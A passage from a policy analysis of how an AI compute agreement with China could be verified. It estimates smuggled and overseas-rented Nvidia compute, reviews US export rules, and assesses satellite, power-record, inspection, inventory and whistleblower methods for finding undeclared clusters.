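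Transit countries do not have the necessary records. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported in November that Malaysia's trade ministry is checking whether companies have re-exported imported chips. On 1 December the minister said that officials lacked proper records of chip customers, according to *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (CNA, 2026). Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025, and the United States introduced licensing for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries in November 2026. These rules should make future imports easier to count, but they cannot supply records for chips already in China.

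Beijing may know more than Washington about the smuggled chips that have reached China. The larger figure in the Malaysian comparison came from China, so Chinese customs had at least recorded the servers, if not the chips inside them. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* also found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in official purchase records for contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. The buyers included a research institute under the industry ministry, which also surveys China's computing centres. Those surveys would reveal large holdings if owners answered honestly. Beijing probably knows less about sellers' stock and about chips in small companies.

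### Are the chips in large clusters?

Under a largest-cluster declaration, smuggled chips matter only if someone has gathered enough of them in one place. Most of the purchases journalists have documented are much smaller than a frontier-scale cluster. One seller told The New York Times that companies bought 200 to 300 chips at a time, and the largest individual orders in Epoch AI's tables range from about 2,000 to 4,800 chips. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites. Among sellers who disclosed how many chips they had, those selling servers had about 1,200 on average and those selling separate cards had about 400.

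To reach 29,000 H100s, a developer would need twelve orders of 2,400, or about 11,600 B200s for the same compute. A large company could make such purchases. One reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold $400 million of chips during the three months when Washington banned the H20, or roughly 18,000 H100e at Epoch AI's conversion. According to the Super Micro indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, most of the servers went to China through a network of brokers. The public evidence does not show how many buyers received them. Grunewald and Fist warn that their listings probably miss the biggest sales, which buyers would negotiate directly.

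The accelerators that analysts have identified at large Chinese sites are Huawei Ascends and H20s. This suggests that smuggled chips are mostly in smaller clusters, or in large ones that outsiders have not found. A cluster of smuggled chips would need as much electricity and cooling as any other of its size, so satellites should have a similar chance of detecting it.

Developers may be using smuggled chips without owning them. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing documents describe Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, as renting banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the documents. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, but the developers could have used those chips outside China.

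Maintenance may limit the size of these clusters. Chips fail often in large training runs, and a single failure can stop the run until engineers replace or bypass the chip. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips, and says it is unclear how well other engineers could repair them. Small groups of chips serving finished models are easier to keep running, because a fault in one group does not stop the others.

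Most smuggled chips may be harmless to a notice rule set at 10^26 FLOP. But a single order of 2,400 H100s would supply eight clusters, each large enough to break a cap set at 10^24 FLOP.

### Why owners would keep quiet

Selling or buying smuggled chips inside China is not illegal, as Epoch AI notes, so their owners face little legal risk there. The greater risk is from the United States, which could sanction a company that admits to holding the chips and prosecute its suppliers. Grunewald and Fist estimate that each of several documented cases from 2024 could have led to penalties of over $200 million.

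An inventory would give American investigators evidence that they struggle to get themselves, because Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what they can do inside China. Grunewald and Fist list the exporter's identity, the names of the people involved and the chips' serial numbers as evidence that would lead directly to enforcement. Each inventory entry would contain a serial number and the current owner's name, and Nvidia could use the number to look up the first buyer. An owner that reported honestly might therefore lose its chip supplier.

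A largest-cluster declaration would expose fewer owners than a complete inventory, but it would give anyone with a large smuggled cluster a reason to split it to stay below the threshold. If several owners did this, the declaration would look complete but omit the clusters Washington most wanted to know about.

### Amnesty, origin-blind counting and buy-back

The United States could offer an amnesty by promising not to punish owners for chips they declare by a fixed date. It could also bar prosecutors from using the declarations against suppliers, while letting them continue cases built on other evidence, such as the case against the Super Micro defendants. A short deadline would be important because a long one would encourage companies to import more chips before it passed. Inspectors could reject any chip made after the cut-off date, but could not easily tell when an older chip had arrived.

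An amnesty would give Washington only a minimum count of the smuggled chips in China. If owners declared 400,000 H100e, that could be all of them or a quarter of them, and either would fit Epoch AI's range. The amnesty would still make later discoveries easier to judge, because an owner caught with an undeclared H100 could no longer cite fear of American penalties as an excuse. Congress would be hard to persuade. Representative Brian Mast responded to the Super Micro case by saying "No American AI chips to China," according to Axios.

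Under origin-blind counting, owners would declare their chips without saying how they got them, and inspectors would not ask. This suits a largest-cluster declaration, whose purpose is to show where the computing power is. But a chip's model often reveals its origin, since an H100 in China is almost certainly smuggled. Declaring only each site's total in H100e would hide the origin, but inspectors could no longer compare the chip count with the electricity supply. A better compromise is to tell a neutral inspectorate which chip models each site has and give Washington only the totals.

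For an inventory, owners could file serial numbers in the coded form suggested for military accelerators, and the inspectorate could withhold from American prosecutors the numbers it reads during spot checks. Both governments would have to trust the inspectorate with information that each would strongly want.

Buying the chips back looks like the weakest of the three options. At the prices in the Super Micro case, 660,000 H100e would cost about $12 billion, and resale prices could double that. The owners may also not want to sell, since DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was chip bans, not funding. A swap for legal chips would be more attractive, especially if Nvidia agreed to service the replacements. But it would take about 660,000 H200s, which are about as fast as H100s, and Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have entered mainland China under the new licences.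 A swap might work for a few large clusters, where it would replace chips of doubtful origin with ones whose serial numbers were already on record.

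## Compute that Chinese firms own or rent abroad

Chinese companies can use banned Nvidia chips in other countries instead of smuggling them into China. ChinaTalk estimates this remote use at about 1,026,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), which is more than the compute from all chips made in China and over a third of its 2.8 million H100e total.

### Owned, reserved and rented chips

A Chinese firm can own accelerators abroad, usually through a local subsidiary, and keep them in its own data centre or in leased space. It can also reserve a whole cluster that a foreign company builds and owns. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. A firm can also rent chips from a cloud provider's shared pool for as long as it needs them.

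| Arrangement | Beijing | Host state | Owner of the chips | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned | Can order the parent company to report | Can inspect the site | Chinese firm, knows everything | Not involved |
| Reserved for one Chinese customer | Can order the customer to report its contract | Can inspect the site, may not know the customer | Usually the provider | Knows the chips and the customer |
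| Ordinary rental | Can ask firms for their bills | Sees only the provider | Usually the provider | Has the only full record of use |

Reserved clusters are the hardest to assign. Tan describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese internet company Tencent access to 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud provider. The provider presumably owns the chips, but Tencent decides how to use them. They are equivalent to about 37,500 H100s. If they are all in one cluster, Tencent could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 77 days.

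### How much compute is involved

ChinaTalk gave each known overseas project a range of possible sizes, with narrower ranges where the number of chips was public. It based the ranges for data centres in America, Europe and other parts of Asia on tender documents and press reports. It then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. A simulation drew values at random from these ranges, and 90 per cent of the results fell between 600,000 and 1.8 million H100e.

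*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of about 9 million. The lower bound is the sum of the rentals that journalists had reported. For the upper bound, King started with the 20 million H100e of leading AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025. He subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left 16 million, and then the chips that cloud companies had set aside for American frontier developers, which left 11 million. Further deductions produced the upper bound.

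The 9 million figure is an upper bound on what exists to rent, and China could reach it only if every other customer in the world stopped renting. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's median is about 1.5 times as large, and a modest adjustment for undiscovered rentals could explain the difference. Both estimates rely on published reports of the same industry, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

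Individual deals whose chip counts are public are small by comparison. The table includes one in Norway, which Morales found in a company's stock-market filings (*China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, 2026). The conversions assume that a Blackwell chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

| Chinese user | Provider or location | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 |
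| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Data centre in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | 5,800 |
| ByteDance | Nscale, in Norway | Over 2,000 B200s | 5,000 |

Together they total about 48,000 H100e, less than 5 per cent of ChinaTalk's median. Most of the rest comes from projects whose size is uncertain. The biggest variable in the simulation is a cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle.

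Cloud companies could narrow the range, but when ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, none would say. King puts American cloud companies' compute at about 16 million H100e. If Chinese customers used 1 per cent of that, they would have 160,000 H100e, enough for five clusters of 29,000. Even less is known about the smaller AI cloud companies, or "neoclouds". ChinaTalk has heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing them for capacity, but doesn't know how many neoclouds agreed.

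ChinaTalk's demand estimate doesn't establish how much compute Chinese firms rent abroad either. Subtracting the 1.8 million H100e inside China from its 2.8 million would leave 1 million rented, but the estimate appears to allow for idle chips twice, and without that double allowance the remainder is negative.

### The sites in Southeast Asia

Southeast Asia accounts for the largest part of ChinaTalk's estimate. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times analysis of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them. By the end of September, American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with ties to China that build, supply or run data centres in the region.

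Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Investment had not slowed by autumn 2026. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports 123.5 billion ringgit for data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of the year. These sums are a poor guide to Chinese compute because they also pay for land, buildings and capacity for other customers.

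The count of 29 sites is more useful for a declaration because it gives inspectors a place to start. It doesn't show how many of the sites exceed a threshold of 29,000 H100e, or whether Chinese firms use a whole site or only one hall.

### Can Chinese firms train large models abroad?

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use their overseas compute for large training runs, because of latency, the delay as data travels over a network. If that were right, a notice rule for frontier training could exclude most of the million H100e.

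Network delay would hold up every step of a training run that joined distant sites, but a developer can avoid this by putting the entire run inside one foreign data centre, where the chips are as close together as they would be in China. The link to China then carries only the engineers' instructions, the training data and occasional copies of the model. Fifteen trillion tokens (fragments of words) take up about 60 terabytes as text, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send in about 13 hours.

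A reader of the ChinaTalk article made the same objection and suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. Those restrictions would matter most for training on customers' conversations or behaviour. A developer could do the main training, the part that needs a frontier-scale cluster, on public text in Malaysia, then move the model to China for the stages that need Chinese users' data.

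Chinese companies appear to train models abroad. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia for their latest language models, and seem to have relied mainly on such chips for their most advanced ones. Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) calls overseas rental a crucial workaround for Chinese developers. Neither account gives the size of a training run, so they are better evidence that Chinese companies train abroad than that any particular run used 10^26 FLOP.

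Smaller rentals also matter. Running at 40 per cent of peak, INF Tech's 2,300 chips could repeat DeepSeek-R1's training in about 20 days and exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in five. Tan argues that these chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one, which is a fair assessment for the largest American models.

### What American law allows

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has regulated Chinese firms' overseas chip purchases for longer than their overseas rentals. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the company itself is in Malaysia. In January 2025, the Biden administration moved this requirement into a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. In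 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme, and exporters began to ask whether the older requirement still applied.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, answered that it had not. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) relays a claim that Chinese-owned subsidiaries had already acquired hundreds of thousands of chips by then. If 200,000 of these were B200s, they would equal 500,000 H100e, half of ChinaTalk's figure for all remote use. The guidance lets genuine data-centre operators keep using their existing chips until further notice, so an agreement would have to count those chips.

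Chinese firms could legally rent compute abroad until November. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply "significant" volumes of compute to Chinese companies. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies with an American parent are exempt from the five-country licence, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the exporter must then report the transaction.

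The new rule controls shipments of chips, so it seems to affect new capacity much more than clusters already in use. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show users of an online shop or a social network. An agreement on compute should not copy that exemption, because ByteDance could switch a cluster from recommending videos to training a language model without moving any chips.

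Data centres inside the United States are a separate gap. Tan explains that supplying a chip to an American company at home is not an export, so BIS has little power over who then rents it. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by treating remote access as an export. An earlier version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. A revised version had passed the House by May 2026, but it is not law. In November, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reported that lawmakers wanted to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which could give the Act another route to becoming law.

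American cloud providers still have no general duty to tell the government which customers are Chinese. The Biden administration proposed a customer-identification rule in January 2024 but never put it into effect. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). These reports would not give a full count of Chinese rentals, because most have been legal and unremarkable.

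The November rule may also make Chinese compute harder to count. Reuters reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and services to domestic alternatives. Nvidia has sales records for the B200s in Johor, and those chips often belong to companies that American courts can reach, but neither is true of Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia. As spending shifts to domestic chips, a list of clusters in China would cover more of the country's compute, but the US government would have fewer records of its own to check the list against.

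### What each standard would miss

Both standards need a rule for deciding which compute counts as China's. The rule can be territorial and go by where the chips are, or control-based and go by which firm directs their use. Under a control-based rule, negotiators could define control as ownership alone or also include long reservations.

| What China declares | Chinese-owned sites abroad | Clusters reserved for a Chinese firm | Ordinary rental |
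|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters in China | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Large clusters its firms own anywhere | Listed | Missed | Missed |
| Large clusters its firms own or have reserved anywhere | Listed | Listed | Missed |
| Every accelerator in China | Missed | Missed | Missed |

An inventory of chips in China would miss all three kinds, even if its totals balanced. A chip shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to Johor never enters China's stock, so it would not show up as missing. If the agreement covered only chips on Chinese and American soil, a Chinese developer could avoid a cap by training in Malaysia without hiding anything.

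A largest-cluster declaration is easier to extend abroad than a complete inventory. Beijing could order a few dozen companies to list every cluster above the threshold that they own or have reserved, in any country. Tencent would then have to declare its 15,000 B200s if they form one cluster. A company might try to avoid declaring a reserved cluster by replacing a five-year contract with a series of monthly ones. To prevent this, the definition of a reservation could include any cluster that one customer has used almost exclusively for three months.

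Extending an inventory abroad would require more governments to take part. Beijing could order Chinese firms to supply serial numbers for chips they own, but firms that rent chips may never see the serial numbers, so the host state or the provider would have to supply them.

### Host-state reports and customer records

The simplest arrangement is for each host state to report every accelerator on its territory once, with its location, its owner and any customer that has reserved it. These reports also make it possible to detect a chip that later leaves for China. That may have happened with the Blackwells at a Shanghai site that Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) links to Megaspeed's founder.

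Host states are poorly prepared for this. Malaysia's trade minister has admitted that officials lack proper records of chip customers, and governments may be reluctant to expose tenants who bring in billions of dollars. But the November rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Its licence applications and exporters' reports should also produce records of new shipments to Malaysia and the other four countries.

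Reports from Beijing and the cloud providers would cover some of the same chips, so the parties could not just add the reports together. Suppose a campus in Johor has 60,000 H100e. A ByteDance subsidiary owns 20,000, and an American provider owns the other 40,000. The provider has reserved 30,000 for Alibaba and rents out 10,000 by the hour, of which Chinese customers use 4,000 on average.

| Report | What it covers | H100e |
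|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Every chip on the campus | 60,000 |
| Beijing | Chips that ByteDance owns and Alibaba has reserved | 50,000 |
| Cloud provider | Its chips that Chinese customers use | 34,000 |

Adding the three reports gives 144,000 H100e on a campus that has 60,000. The parties should take the total only from Malaysia's report and use the other reports to identify who controls the chips. They would then know that Chinese firms control 50,000 and use another 4,000 on average. If Beijing declared only 20,000, inspectors would ask about Alibaba's reservation rather than conclude that 30,000 chips were missing.

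The same mistake can distort national comparisons. For example, adding ChinaTalk's Chinese total to Epoch AI's American one would count many rented chips in both countries.

Ordinary rental needs to be measured in chip-hours rather than chips, because the number of chips a customer uses can change every hour. Providers already bill by time. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or about 70 million H100-hours. Providers could report any customer that uses more than a tenth of that, 7 million H100-hours, within 100 days. A neutral body would add up each customer's use across providers, and could ask what a customer nearing 70 million was doing. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would be far harder to enforce this way, because a run of that size takes only 700,000 H100-hours, and many ordinary businesses could use that much.

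Customer records are useful only if they name the ultimate parent company. In the Norwegian case, Nscale's customer was a Singaporean company called Spring, which accounted for 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Morales found that Nscale's filings for an American stock-market listing never mentioned ByteDance directly, and that a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. A neutral body adding up use by company name would have attributed those 2,000 chips to Singapore. Tan warns that renters can also hide behind anonymous shell companies, disguise their internet addresses and split a run between data centres.

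Beijing could help by requiring Chinese groups to list their foreign subsidiaries. Matching that list against providers' customers would identify companies like Spring, but not shell companies whose owners had hidden them from Beijing too. Providers could look for those by checking who pays the bills and whether several apparently unrelated customers use the same model files. Checking files would intrude on customers' privacy, so the parties might reserve it for accounts that use millions of H100-hours.

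## Finding clusters that were not declared

Whichever standard China accepted, other governments would have to look for undeclared clusters. Even if an inventory showed that some compute was unaccounted for, they would still have to find the building that housed it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten verification methods by how much cooperation they need. A government can use five of them without the suspected state's permission. Three require that state to admit inspectors, and two depend on features built into the chips. The table covers the methods most relevant to a hidden cluster in China. Its last column gives Scher and colleagues' ratings, from the MIRI draft agreement, of how well each method would work for checking on another country.

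| Method | What it observes | Needs China's cooperation? | Smallest cluster for which it is "very useful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment, generators, substations | No | 10,000 H100e |
| Power records | Large, steady electricity use | Usually | 10,000 H100e |
| Supplier records | Sales of chips, servers and other equipment | Yes, for Chinese suppliers | 16 H100e |
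| Inspections on suspicion | The hardware itself | Yes | 100 H100e |
| Interviews | What staff know, and whether their accounts agree | Yes | None, but somewhat useful from 16 H100e |
| Whistleblowers | What staff choose to report | No, but it helps | 16 H100e |
| National intelligence | Informants, communications, computer networks | No | None, but somewhat useful from 16 H100e |

These ratings are judgements, not test results. Researchers also disagree about whether a government could get power records without help. Wasil and colleagues count energy monitoring among the methods a government can use alone, because spies could get data from the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that electricity companies would have to help.

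### What analysts can see from above

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a large cluster needs cooling equipment that usually extends outside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. In China, the substation is often inside a building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible. Analysts estimate a site's IT power from the number and size of the fans, and about 80 per cent of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

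Huawei's campus at Horinger shows how much analysts can learn this way. According to Epoch AI, builders began clearing the land in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, which would have given a foreign government 20 months' warning. Only two of the campus's three zones have enough cooling for AI, so Epoch AI's analysts exclude the third. In March 2026, Building 4 had cooling towers but no visible water vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so they judged that it was not fully working. By May, the fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

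But the analysts already knew about Horinger, where construction began with an official ceremony. Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and existing databases, then uses satellite images to confirm and measure them. The analysts sometimes search an area by eye, which is how they found a group of Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that the company had built there. Searching all of China without a lead would be a much bigger job, and nobody has published a test of it.

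### The floor at 10 megawatts

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a cluster each method could detect. They concluded that facilities of about 10,000 H100e, which use about 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect.

Their reasoning is based on cooling. A cluster of 10,000 H100e fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower at all, and most of those are small rooftop units, so a large cooling array beside a small building looks odd. Clusters of 1,000 H100e typically use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container, cooled by the kind of air conditioning found on 43 per cent of American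 commercial buildings.

The main test of this reasoning is Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres. It identified every facility above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four facilities are too few to establish precisely how small a site the program can find. None of them was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the threshold might be anywhere in that range. Even a program that could find half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities.

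A perfect score above 10 megawatts also doesn't account for false alarms. If analysts ran such a program on 100,000 large buildings in China and it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, they would have to rule out a thousand buildings.

Epoch AI's experience suggests that outside researchers can't reliably find data centres as small as 10 megawatts. It warns that its methods can miss data centres below 100 megawatts, because the press is less likely to report them. A 100-megawatt data centre with the VNET campus's ratio of computing power to electricity would have about 56,000 H100e, nearly twice a threshold of 29,000. Some larger buildings are also hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard design, for example, can house tens of thousands of its Trainium accelerators but has no obvious fans outside.

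### Why the margin is thin

A threshold of 29,000 H100e, which is needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, is about three times the floor of 10,000. The actual margin depends on the chips, because the analysts look for signs of electricity use and some chips do far more arithmetic per megawatt than others. The table applies the ratios of arithmetic to power at four known sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten's round figure for the H100.

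| Chips | H100e that 10 MW can run | Power for 29,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H20, as at Zhangbei | 1,900 | 153 MW |
| Ascend 910B and 910C, as at Horinger | 4,800 | 61 MW |
| Ascend 910C, as at the VNET campus | 5,600 | 52 MW |
| H100 | 10,000 | 29 MW |
| Newer Nvidia chips, as at Stargate Abilene in Texas | 12,400 | 23 MW |

A cluster of Huawei chips at the threshold would use five or six times as much power as the smallest sites that Clymer's program could reliably find. One built from the newest Nvidia chips would use little more than twice as much. Chinese buyers have had no legal way to import those Nvidia chips, so the clusters closest to the program's detection limit would be made of smuggled ones.

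The margin also shrinks if a developer trains in 8-bit numbers, which reduces the requirement to 14,500 H100e, or about 12 megawatts of the newest chips. A cheater who spread the run over a year would need only 7,900 H100e at 16-bit precision, which is below the floor for H100s, though not for Ascends. This is a bigger problem for a cap at 10^26 FLOP than for a notice rule. Satellite images would not help find the 290 H100e that could break a cap at 10^24 FLOP.

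All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten write that nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, although hiding one of 100,000 would be difficult. They stress that the effect of concealment is very uncertain and give no probabilities. A threshold of 29,000 H100e falls inside this range, so a satellite search that found nothing would be good evidence that China had not forgotten a cluster, but much weaker evidence that it had not hidden one. Raising the threshold to 100,000 would make undeclared clusters harder to hide, but on current public evidence China would then have only one site to declare.

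### Finding owners and finding sites

Analysts have traced far more AI chips to their owners than to their locations. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them (78 per cent) to the companies that owned them, but had located facilities holding only 15 per cent.

A few large companies buy most of the chips, and their purchases show up in financial reports, but finding each site takes an address, a permit or a photograph. Epoch AI had also put much less effort into sites. Its database covered only 13 data centres at launch, all in the United States. It has since grown to 96 sites, and in December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent.

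Coverage of China is much lower. The five known Chinese sites hold about a fifth of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates are in the country, and only an eighth of the 2.7 million that may be there once Huawei's 2026 production is added. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States, so stricter criteria for China don't explain the gap. One likely reason is that its analysts rely heavily on building and air-quality permits, and they warn that countries vary widely in how they publish these.

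The high figure for owners doesn't apply to China either. The 15.7 million chips exclude 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to "China" without naming companies. For some Chinese chips, including those at the VNET campus, analysts know the site but are unsure of the owner.

Inspectors checking a largest-cluster declaration need to know where the sites are, because they can visit a building without knowing whose chips are inside. An inventory requires knowing who owns the chips, because a government can order a known owner to say where its chips are. American officials could give that order to Amazon or Meta, but they would have to rely on Beijing to give it to owners in China.

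### Power and supplier records

Electricity records could help narrow the search. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, whereas a data centre's use is high and nearly constant. Electricity companies would notice a new load of 10 megawatts, but they could not tell from its size whether it was an AI cluster. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The average site could draw 75 megawatts, more than a threshold-sized cluster of Ascends.

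The list of candidates grows quickly as clusters get smaller. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The estimate for data centres above 10 megawatts is probably too low, partly because it misses Chinese facilities.

Power records are most useful for checking leads from satellite images. They might show that an ordinary-looking building uses far more electricity than expected, or help establish that a site with suspicious cooling towers is something else, such as a dairy. Beijing could do much of this work itself, since the industry ministry has already added computing facilities to its energy inspections. Foreign inspectors would want to see the electricity companies' own records rather than a government summary, because a government hiding a cluster could leave it out of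 the summary.

Supplier records can reveal a site before it starts drawing power. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest looking at suppliers' public statements and private documents. Scher and colleagues would let international inspectors check samples of sales records instead of reading them all. Foreign companies could hand over their records without Beijing's permission. But a cluster with Huawei chips in Chinese servers might leave few traces in those records.

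### Inspections on suspicion

Inspectors eventually have to go inside a suspected building to confirm whether it holds a cluster. Scher and colleagues think the answer would then be obvious, because nothing else looks like rows of server racks and the cooling they need. Their draft treaty allows "challenge inspections", modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, when there is credible information about a suspected site. The inspected country must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another country may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

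A day's notice of an inspection should be too short for anyone to empty a frontier-scale cluster. A hall of 29,000 H100s, at eight to a server, holds about 3,600 servers. Workers would have to remove two and a half servers every minute for 24 hours and get them past the officials outside.

The approval rule is a bigger problem. The draft requires consensus in an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so China could veto an inspection of its own site. A refusal would look suspicious, but it would leave the United States without proof. A better rule would let an inspection go ahead unless a large majority of the council voted to stop it, although the council would first need more than two members. Both governments might resist this rule because it would also apply to their own military sites.

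The draft also limits each country to 20 challenge inspections a year. If satellite images and power records flagged a hundred suspicious buildings in China, inspectors would need five years to visit them all, so the power records would first have to rule out most of them. Baker and colleagues classify such inspections as a supplement to stronger methods, because inspectors have to know where to go.

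### How an inventory limits what could be hidden

A hidden cluster cannot contain more chips than are unaccounted for worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten use this to set a rough upper limit. They expect that further research could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, leaving around a million. That limit is too high to be much use, because they already consider a cluster of about 100,000 chips difficult to hide.

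An inventory could set a tighter limit on the size of any cluster China could hide. Even if China's declared total exactly matched the expected stock, it could have a hidden cluster as large as the error in the expected figure. The table uses the upper ends of the 90 per cent ranges calculated earlier for public estimates and company books.

| Basis of the account | Largest hidden cluster |
|---|---|
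| Public estimates, including smuggled chips | 640,000 H100e |
| Public estimates, legal and domestic chips only | 284,000 H100e |
| Company books, legal and domestic chips only | 19,000 H100e |

If the inventory relied on public estimates, it would add almost nothing to a satellite search, because both limits are far above 100,000 H100e. With access to company books, it could rule out a hidden cluster of 29,000 H100e made from legal or domestic chips, which satellite images cannot do if the owner conceals the site. The limit would also apply to the total number of hidden chips, so it would cover a cluster split between several buildings.

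Both methods work worst on smuggled chips. These chips don't appear in the records, and the newest ones do so much computation per megawatt that a cluster of them would be the hardest to find in overhead imagery. An inventory would make it much harder for a state to hide Ascend chips but would do little to stop it from hiding Blackwells.

A largest-cluster declaration sets no such limit, because it can legally leave out any number of chips in smaller clusters.

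### The people who would know

Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about finding hidden clusters. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations by itself. Three use technology in or around the chips and need years of further development before states could trust them. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, and states could start using them with little preparation. Baker and colleagues rank all three above satellite images, which they consider too easy for a determined state to evade.

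Building and running a frontier project takes a lot of people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Chinese teams are smaller. Scher and colleagues counted 199 authors on the DeepSeek-V3 paper, 177 on the Qwen3 paper and 168 on the Kimi K2 paper. These figures probably exclude the builders, electricians and technicians who work on the data centres.

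The protection these numbers offer depends on how likely each person is to talk. The table gives the chance that at least one person discloses a secret project within a year, if each decides independently.

| People who know | Each has a 0.1% chance of talking | Each has a 1% chance of talking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

A project the size of DeepSeek-V3 would probably leak if its staff were like ordinary employees, but probably not if the state had chosen them for their loyalty. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for a secret Chinese project, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes is unclear. They also warn that AI could take over much of the engineering work, leaving fewer people who could leak. AI would take longer to replace the staff who build and maintain the data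 centres, who are the most likely to know where a hidden cluster is.

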